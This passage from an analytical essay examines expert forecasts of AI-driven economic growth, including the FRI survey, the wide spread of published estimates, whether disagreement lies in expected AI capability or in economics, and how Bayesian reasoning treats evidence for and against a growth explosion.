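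The economists' explanations are familiar from Vinding's argument and from the history of computers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they expected adoption to be slow and uneven, power and chips to be in limited supply, and ageing and trade wars to slow growth. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

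The lack of a precedent is itself a fact about the growth record, so these forecasts aren't wholly separate evidence for the same conclusion. The survey may have strengthened this dependence by showing charts of past growth next to its questions. Karger and his colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to those charts.

Medians also hide the forecasts furthest from them. Bayesian Investor's writer, who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, says in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that he took part as a superforecaster. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, the level at which Karger and his colleagues capped answers in part of their analysis.

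Published estimates cover a far wider range. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collects forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, while scenarios by Anton Korinek reach growth of 18 percent a year. Per year, these figures differ by a factor of more than 200. AI Frontiers gives the difference as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate.

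Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. The overall probability is lower for anyone who doubts that such AI will be developed. For example, someone who gives it a 60 percent chance, and thinks growth can't explode any other way, would get an overall probability of about 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5).

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

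Tom Cunningham compiled growth forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues agree in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), noting that AI researchers usually assume artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can), while most economists don't, and that the lowest estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4.

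Karger and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of economists' forecasts, a measure of their spread, into its sources. For growth up to 2030, about 84 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. The other 16 percent comes from disagreement between economists, almost all of it about what growth would be in a given AI scenario. Differences in how likely they think each scenario is account for only 0.3 percent of the total.

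A rough calculation shows why the last number is so small. The bottom quarter of economists give rapid AI progress a chance of 7 percent or less, and the top quarter give it 20 percent or more. But economists expect growth to be only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid AI progress than without it, so moving from 7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by just 0.13 points. Within the moderate scenario alone, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts run from 2.2 to 3.0 percent, a range of 0.8 points.

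This result depends on who answers the survey. For someone who thinks rapid AI progress would bring 30 percent growth, the same change in probability would move the growth forecast by about 3.6 percentage points, and the pace of AI progress would be the most important question. Cunningham can therefore be right about the extreme published forecasts while Karger and his colleagues are right about economists.

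The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI's capabilities, so one respondent might imagine AI that only just qualifies and another might imagine something far more capable. Karger and his colleagues accept that this could make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They doubt that the effect is large, because respondents described broadly similar AI in their written explanations.

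The rapid scenario's wording matters even more for the threshold version, because AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks may still leave essential ones to them. In a weak-links economy, those tasks could keep growth at ordinary rates. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth in that scenario hasn't necessarily ruled out an explosion once machines can do those tasks too.

A second survey gives some support to the view that economics is the main obstacle. In February 2026, another expert panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the first survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

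### Rising growth has to count too

If slowing growth lowers the probability of an explosion, growth that didn't slow would have had to raise it. In the opening example, slowing growth had a probability of 0.1 on the gradual version and 0.6 on the others, so the absence of a slowdown must have had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. That observation would have raised the forecast from 10 percent to 15.3. Weighted by how likely each observation was beforehand, the two possible forecasts average out to the original 10 percent:

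0.575 × 6.1 + 0.425 × 15.3 = 10

A forecaster can't reasonably expect new evidence to move their forecast in a known direction. A sceptic who would have dismissed a boom as temporary can't count a slowdown as evidence against an explosion. Similarly, if an optimist dismisses the slowdown because the explosion comes only at the end, they can't claim that a small increase in growth shows the explosion has begun.

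The same reasoning applies to the recent rise in American productivity growth, from 1.5 percent a year before the pandemic to 2.2 percent since. Suppose an increase of that size was twice as probable under the gradual version as under the other two hypotheses. Starting from the figures in the first table, the chance of an explosion would rise from 6.1 to 6.9 percent. The change is small because the slowdown had already lowered the probability of the gradual version to less than 1 percent, and because a return to the post-war average is unsurprising without an explosion. A forecaster who had started with more weight on the gradual version would have to raise their estimate more, just as they should have lowered it more after the earlier slowdown.

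Evidence for and against an AI growth explosion has to get the same scrutiny. If we give slow growth less weight because the population is ageing, then a worker shortage that raises output per hour has to count against crediting AI with the recovery.

A correct forecast also supports a view only over rival views that predicted something else. In an appendix first added in 2023, Vinding put the chance that American or world output would more than double by 2027 below 10 percent. He was almost certainly right, but nearly everyone who expects an explosion later in the century would have said the same, so his success hardly favours his view over theirs.

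The lack of visible effects so far is evidence that they won't come, unless they were equally unlikely to have appeared by now under every hypothesis. The longer the expected delay, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1. AI Frontiers argues that the lack of effects is not evidence, which is the opposite mistake or close to it.

AI Frontiers suggests observations that could distinguish between the forecasts sooner than GDP can. If AI can do only tasks with clear measures of success, copywriters' wages should fall while those of nurses, teachers and builders hold up. If AI is gradually becoming able to do harder tasks too, pay gaps between occupations should shrink as adoption spreads, faster than retraining can explain. And if AI is automating invention, patents per dollar of research should start to rise. A forecaster could write down the probability of each result under each hypothesis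 before the data arrive, which would make it much harder to explain away an unwelcome result.
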